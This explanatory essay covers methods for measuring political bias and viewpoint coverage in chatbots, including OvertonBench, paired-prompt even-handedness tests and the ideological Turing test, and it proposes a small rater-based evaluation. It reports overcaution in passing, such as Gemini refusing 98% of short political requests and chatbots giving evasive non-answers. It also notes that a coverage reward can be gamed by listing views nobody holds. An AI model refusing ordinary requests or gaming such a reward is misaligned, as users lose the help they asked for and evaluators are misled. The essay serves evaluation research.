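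The method of comparison makes that phrase hard to interpret. Each party's position on a proposal is scored −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be 1 point from any party with a mild position and 2 points from any party with a strong one. Its closest party would be the one with the fewest strong positions, even though the model had written nothing in that party's favour. OpenAI's model comes closest to this case because most of its texts were neutral.

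### What could cause a centrist score

A model can get a centrist score because training averaged raters' choices, because it is cautious, because it favors the status quo, or because its answers fall on opposing sides and average out. Each of these causes would need a different test.

| Possible cause | How to recognise it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of opposed answers | Separate texts take opposite sides | Clear for Grok on a third legal gender |
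| Preference for the status quo | The model rejects progressive and conservative changes equally often | Good for Grok and Mistral in German, but Mistral's votes depend on the language |
| Caution | The model writes neutral texts or refuses | Fits OpenAI's model in Sweden, but so would averaging |
| Averaging raters' choices | Answers change when developers combine the same choices differently | Neither study tested this |

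Caution and averaging are the hardest to separate, because both can produce a neutral text. Refusals are a better sign of caution. In the Swiss study, Google's Gemini refused 98% of the requests in German when it had only a short summary, but 13% when it had the full text. A safeguard that reacts to short political questions might produce that difference, but averaging raters' preferences about immigration or pensions wouldn't obviously do so. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that most of the companies "seem to strive for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". That's a plausible explanation, but the study covered only the finished texts, not how the companies had trained their models.

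Neither study ties any of these causes to training. Barmettler considers training on human preferences the most likely reason that models from different countries answer the questionnaire so similarly, but didn't test this. The earlier research that Barmettler cites found that models are near the political centre after their initial training on text, and that later training moves them to the left. If so, the later training moved their questionnaire answers away from the middle. This is consistent with the Borda theorem, because the middle of a group of raters can be well to the left of the middle of a parliament.

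A developer could test the effect of averaging by training two copies of a model on the same comparisons, one using the raters' separate choices and the other using the majority vote on each pair. The copies should differ most on questions like the 60–40 example, where the two methods pick different winners. If both gave the same bland answers, averaging would probably not be the cause. Outsiders can't run this test because they lack the raters' choices and a copy of the model from before this stage of training.

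Someone with access only to the finished chatbot can check for two of the causes in a few minutes. They can ask the same question several times, requesting an essay, a speech and a short post, and see whether the answers take different sides. They can also reverse the proposal. If a chatbot advises against raising the refugee limit from 40,000 to 60,000, they can start a new conversation in which the limit is already 60,000 and ask whether to lower it to 40,000. A chatbot that says no both times is defending whatever the current law is, and its answers reveal very little about how many refugees the country should admit.

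## Test whether each side recognises itself in the answer

To learn whether people on either side of the refugee debate would recognise their own views in a chatbot's answer, someone has to find out what they think and compare it with what the chatbot wrote. Asking the chatbot the question in reverse won't show this.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend using two measures together. *Coverage* is the share of people's views that the answer includes. *Validity* is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold.

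coverage = views in the answer that people hold / all the views people hold

validity = views in the answer that people hold / all the views in the answer

Suppose a survey finds four views on refugees: admit none, admit about 20,000, admit about 100,000, and have no limit. A chatbot writes, "Some people want about 20,000, because there aren't enough homes. Others want about 100,000, because the country can afford to help. Many would prefer 60,000." The answer includes two of the four views, so its coverage is 50%. It describes three views, two of which the survey found, so its validity is 67%.

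Suppose the chatbot averages the views and writes only, "The country should admit about 60,000." Nobody in the survey holds that view, so the answer's validity is 0/1. It also leaves out all four views that people do hold, so its coverage is 0/4. If the survey had found a fifth group that wanted 60,000, the same answer would have a validity of 1/1 and a coverage of 1/5.

Each measure is easy to cheat when used alone. A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, including ones nobody holds, or get perfect validity by stating only one popular view. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend merging paraphrases, so that an answer gets no extra credit for repeating a point.

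Models may achieve validity much more easily than coverage. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five fairly small models with people on creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for everyday objects. On that task, 94% of the models' suggestions were close to something a person had suggested, but they came close to only 35% of the people's suggestions. A second group of people, giving the same number of answers, came close to 89%. The models were especially likely to miss unusual ideas. This task didn't involve political opinions, but a chatbot that described only the most common arguments about refugees would show the same pattern.

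### How many views do answers cover?

*Overton pluralism* is the aim of setting out the range of reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society considers acceptable at a given time. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for it called OvertonBench, with 60 questions and 1,208 participants chosen to resemble the US population. Fifteen political questions came from the earlier study of how Americans perceive slant, and the other 45 covered subjects such as religion, family and work.

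Each participant did the following for three questions:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered by an answer if the group holding it rated the answer at least 4 on average. The groups seem to reflect real differences in opinion, because people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

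On average, the models covered 39% of the groups. The best, DeepSeek V3, covered about 42%, and the worst, Gemma 3, covered 35%. Coverage reached only 69% even when a group counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. These models are now old, so the scores are better evidence of how much an answer can miss than of how today's chatbots perform.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a weighted score, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The two scores can be very different:

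| Question | Model | Groups covered | Share of people in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Gun control | Each of the other seven | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Death penalty | o4-mini | 6 of 9 | 46% |
| Death penalty | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 9 | 3% |

About 60 people answered each question, so the 3% in the last row is two people. Each of those "groups" must have had a single member. The unweighted score gives that one person as much influence as a group of 30. The weighted score avoids this, but it would barely penalise an answer for leaving out a small minority. An evaluator should look at both scores, and probably ignore groups of one or two.

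The low scores also reflect a demanding standard. People who agree on gun control may still disagree about whether an answer expresses their view, which can bring a group's average below 4. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so an answer that invented a fourth camp would lose points only if this annoyed the raters.

An answer that seems neutral can still have poor coverage. A vague, centrist answer, for example, might offend nobody but represent few people's views. Among the seven models that were also in the perceived-slant study, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (absolute correlation 0.41), but with so few models this could easily be due to chance.

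Asking people is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted rankings, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation drops to about 0.26, mostly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. Gemini's predictions might help a developer discard weak drafts, but they're a poor substitute for asking people whether they feel represented.

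### When the chatbot knows what the user thinks

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that language models' answers covered fewer viewpoints when the user stated a belief. Their method, PluralEval, involved breaking comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims, grouping the claims that made the same point, and checking how many groups a model's answer included.

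This result matters for testing chatbots because a test that uses only neutral questions would miss it. However, Reddit users aren't typical of the public. The paper's reviewers also asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had asked people to check the step that matches claims to answers. That makes the matching more credible, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the comments would feel represented.

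### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can also reward coverage during training. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (February 2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. The reward rose as the list matched more perspectives in a reference set, and fell when the list repeated itself. Each item could match only one reference perspective, so a single vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several.

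The training worked well by its own measure, in which another model checked whether the answers expressed each reference perspective. Before training, a model with three billion parameters scored an average of 16.6 with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when told to give several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 and also beat a model with 20 billion parameters.

But the reward did not penalise a view that nobody holds, as long as it differed from the others on the list. A machine had also written the reference perspectives, and people only reviewed them. A model trained this way could learn to produce a long, varied list that few people on any side would recognise. Adding validity to the reward would help, but the developer would first need to find out which views people hold.

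### Matching requests from opposing sides

Coverage is a good measure of a single answer to an open question. But users also ask for help with one side of an argument, and a chatbot may do a better job for one side than the other. Anthropic's paired-prompt test, published in November 2025, is meant to measure *even-handedness*, or whether a chatbot helps both sides equally well. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example pair in which one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care and the other is to argue that it weakens it.

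A grading model compares the two answers and judges three things:

- **Even-handedness.** Are both answers equally detailed and engaged, or does one side get three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points?
- **Opposing perspectives.** Do the answers acknowledge counterarguments?
- **Refusals.** Does the model do what the user asked?

These are the even-handedness scores from three rounds:

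| Round | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| | Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| | Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% each |

The first round's figures are from Fortune and the second round's are from Anthropic. The 99% comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), which attributes it to an Anthropic post but reports finding no details of how many pairs the company used or which model graded them.

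The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, also tried 36 pairs of its own. A grader from another company judged two of the new Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That's encouraging, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a 99% score from a 95% one. Even a model that was even-handed only 92% of the time would get all 36 right about once in 20 tries.

A high score doesn't mean an answer covers most views. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act and never mention people who want the government to insure everyone.

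### Should a model grade other models?

One objection to the paired-prompt test is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. If Claude has a political lean, it might not detect the same lean in an answer. It might also give higher scores to answers written in its own style. The 2025 scores don't suggest much favouritism, since Google's and xAI's models both scored higher than Claude, but this doesn't rule out a political lean that all of them share.

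As a check, Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two graders' ratings had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals, so they mostly agreed about which answers were better. But correlation doesn't show whether either grader was too generous. If GPT-5 had rated every pair exactly ten points higher than Claude did, the correlation would have been perfect.

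The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, such as an answer that said only that the issue is complex. Claude marked such pairs down, so Llama's score of 66% depends partly on which model did the grading.

Two answers can be perfectly even when both are evasive. For example, one user asks for an essay in favour of a carbon tax, another asks for one against it, and both get a paragraph about how reasonable people disagree instead of an essay. The separate grade for refusals should catch this if the grader counts a polite non-answer as a refusal. The published disagreement between Claude and GPT-5 is about pairs with one evasive answer, so it doesn't show how either grader treats pairs with two. Anyone using an even-handedness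 score should therefore also check the refusal score and read a few of the pairs.

Paired requests can miss other kinds of bias too. The types of bias listed in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* include dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes, and amplifying whatever stance the user expressed. A model could do either to both sides equally and still look even-handed.

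### Labelling arguments as left or right

Schaul's June 2026 test for the Washington Post more simply measured whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Its advantage is that readers can check the labels themselves. The rerun without the test's instructions showed that the results depended heavily on them, but two other choices also matter.

The selection of questions can make an accurate chatbot look biased if the evidence on many of them happens to support one party's position. The way arguments are labelled can also affect the result. "Executing prisoners costs more than imprisoning them for life" is an argument against the death penalty, so a grader might well label it as left-leaning, but a conservative who wants to cut public spending could make it too. Labelling arguments by the policy they support will therefore give different results from labelling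 them by the values behind them.

The label "both" also doesn't measure the quality of the arguments. An answer with four strong arguments for a carbon tax and one feeble argument against it still counts as "both". A balanced total can also hide how a model achieved it, as the Swedish averages did. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* asks whether a model with a perfectly central score is drawing on diverse perspectives, consistently endorsing centrism or splitting the difference.

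### The ideological Turing test

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a way to find out whether people understand their opponents. Someone writes as if they held the opposing view, and people who do hold it try to tell the imitation from sincere writing by their own side. Caplan called this the *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

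Suppose opponents of a carbon tax read 20 short essays against it, ten by other opponents and ten by a chatbot. The chatbot passes if the readers can tell who wrote each essay only about half the time, no better than guessing. It fails if they keep spotting its essays because they contain a line such as opponents "don't care about the climate", and the evaluator then knows which sentence to fix.

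Chatbots have a recognisable style, so judges may identify an essay by its tidy paragraphs rather than its politics. A better test is to ask them whether the essay states their view as they would. This test also suits balanced accounts, which aren't written to pass as the work of one side.

Anthropic has adopted the idea as a goal. According to Fortune, the instructions that accompany Claude's conversations include being able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test" when describing opposing views. The paired-prompt test doesn't check this directly, because its judge is a model, not a supporter of either side. OvertonBench comes closer, since people rate how well an answer represents their own perspective. So does Stray's measure of equal approval. But someone can approve of an answer as fair without thinking it makes their case as they would.

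### A small test to run

An evaluator with a modest budget could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Choose the questions.** Pick ten that users really ask. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company estimates that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude ask whom or what to vote for. People more often ask things like where candidates stand on an issue, so a test made up entirely of "Who should I vote for?" would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

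2. **Find out what people think.** Before seeing any answers, ask about 100 people to state their view on each question and vote on each other's statements. Keep every view that at least 5% of them hold, including views that don't belong to either main side.

3. **Collect the answers.** Ask each question in a new conversation, once neutrally and once after stating a belief from each side. Then request an essay for each side.

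4. **Recruit the raters.** Find about 100 people from each main side, and at least 30 who hold each of the other views. Ask them, "Does this answer state your view, and your reasons, as you would state them?" Have them mark any sentence they object to.

5. **Calculate the scores.** Work out coverage and validity, the share of each group who say yes, and the gap between the main sides. Have someone else check the facts.

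The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as failure. One reasonable rule is that an answer fails if fewer than 60% of any group recognise their view in it, if recognition rates for the main sides differ by more than 15 points, or if it attributes to people a view that none of the raters hold. A threshold above 60% might be unfair, since even people in the same OvertonBench group approved of only 85% of each other's statements. With 100 raters on each side, a gap of less than about 13 points could be due to chance.

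Suppose four answers about refugees get these results:

| Answer | Want about 20,000 | Want about 100,000 | Want none | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 60,000 would be reasonable" | 14% | 17% | 3% | Fails |
| Argues for 100,000 | 11% | 83% | 2% | Fails |
| Describes the two main sides | 74% | 78% | 9% | Fails |
| Describes all three views | 71% | 75% | 66% | Passes |

The first answer has the smallest gap between the main sides, three points, because both dislike it almost equally. The third answer does well with both main sides but leaves out people who want no refugees, and nobody would have discovered this omission without asking them.

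An established fact should stay in the answer even if one side marks the answer down for it. But if opponents of a carbon tax object that the answer gives only their weakest reason, the writer should replace it with the reason they would have given, then show the new version to a fresh group of opponents. If the chatbot covers three views after a neutral question but only one after the user mentions how they vote, it has failed and its answers need another check, even if the neutral answer passed.
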